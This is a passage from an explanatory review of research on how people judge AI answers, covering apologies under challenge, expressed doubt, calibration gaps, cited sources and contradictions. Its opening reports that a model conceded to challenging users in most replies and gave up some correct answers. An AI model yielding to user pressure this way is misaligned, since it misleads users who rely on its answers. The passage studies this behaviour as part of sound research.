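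Apologies can be just as misleading. When its answers to MMLU questions were challenged in Lee's experiment, OLMo-2-7B began 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, but it changed only about 20% of its right answers. Users are better off judging a reply by its final answer and any new work than by the apology.

### Doubts, sources and contradictions

A model can express doubt in its first answer, before anyone challenges it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its users. Their calibration gap is the difference in how closely the model's confidence and users' confidence in the model match its accuracy. Their discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model and its users can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

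People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to express the models' internal confidence in words.

The way an AI words its doubt can also affect people's accuracy. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and others, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, as in the title, people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

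A model's expressed doubt can be only as useful as its ability to recognise its own errors. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models are typically more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. That is well above chance, but a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

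Cited sources had a better effect than explanations in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations increased acceptance of right answers more, but didn't reduce acceptance of wrong ones. People have to open the links to check an answer, though, and participants in the 2024 experiment rarely did. And in the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians mostly abandoned their own correct answers when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one.

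Contradictions also made people more sceptical, but users can't count on finding them. Only 3 of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

### Which of these behaviours have been tried with users

Challenging a model would be most informative if the model corrected its mistakes far more often than it abandoned correct answers, showed the new work behind any change, and responded more to evidence than to insistence. Researchers have measured all three behaviours using scripted or simulated users. None of those experiments had people challenge a model and then decide whether to accept its final answer, so the effect of challenges on a team's accuracy is unknown.

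Researchers have tested how people respond to AI answers that express doubt, cite sources or contain contradictions, but mostly with answers prepared in advance, so participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people questioned ChatGPT freely. The researchers suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources, asking how confident it was and challenging its previous answer. Participants treated contradictions as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable and looked for sources to check its details. The study examined what affected their reliance on ChatGPT. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the follow-ups made participants more accurate.

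In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants reset the conversation between questions to expose inconsistencies, which came closer to using the model's reactions as evidence. A user who doubts an answer can do something similar by asking the question again in a new conversation, without saying which answer they prefer. An experiment could test whether this works better than asking "Are you sure?" by assigning people to one method or the other, with a third group seeing only the model's first answer. The researchers would measure the model's reversal rates beforehand.
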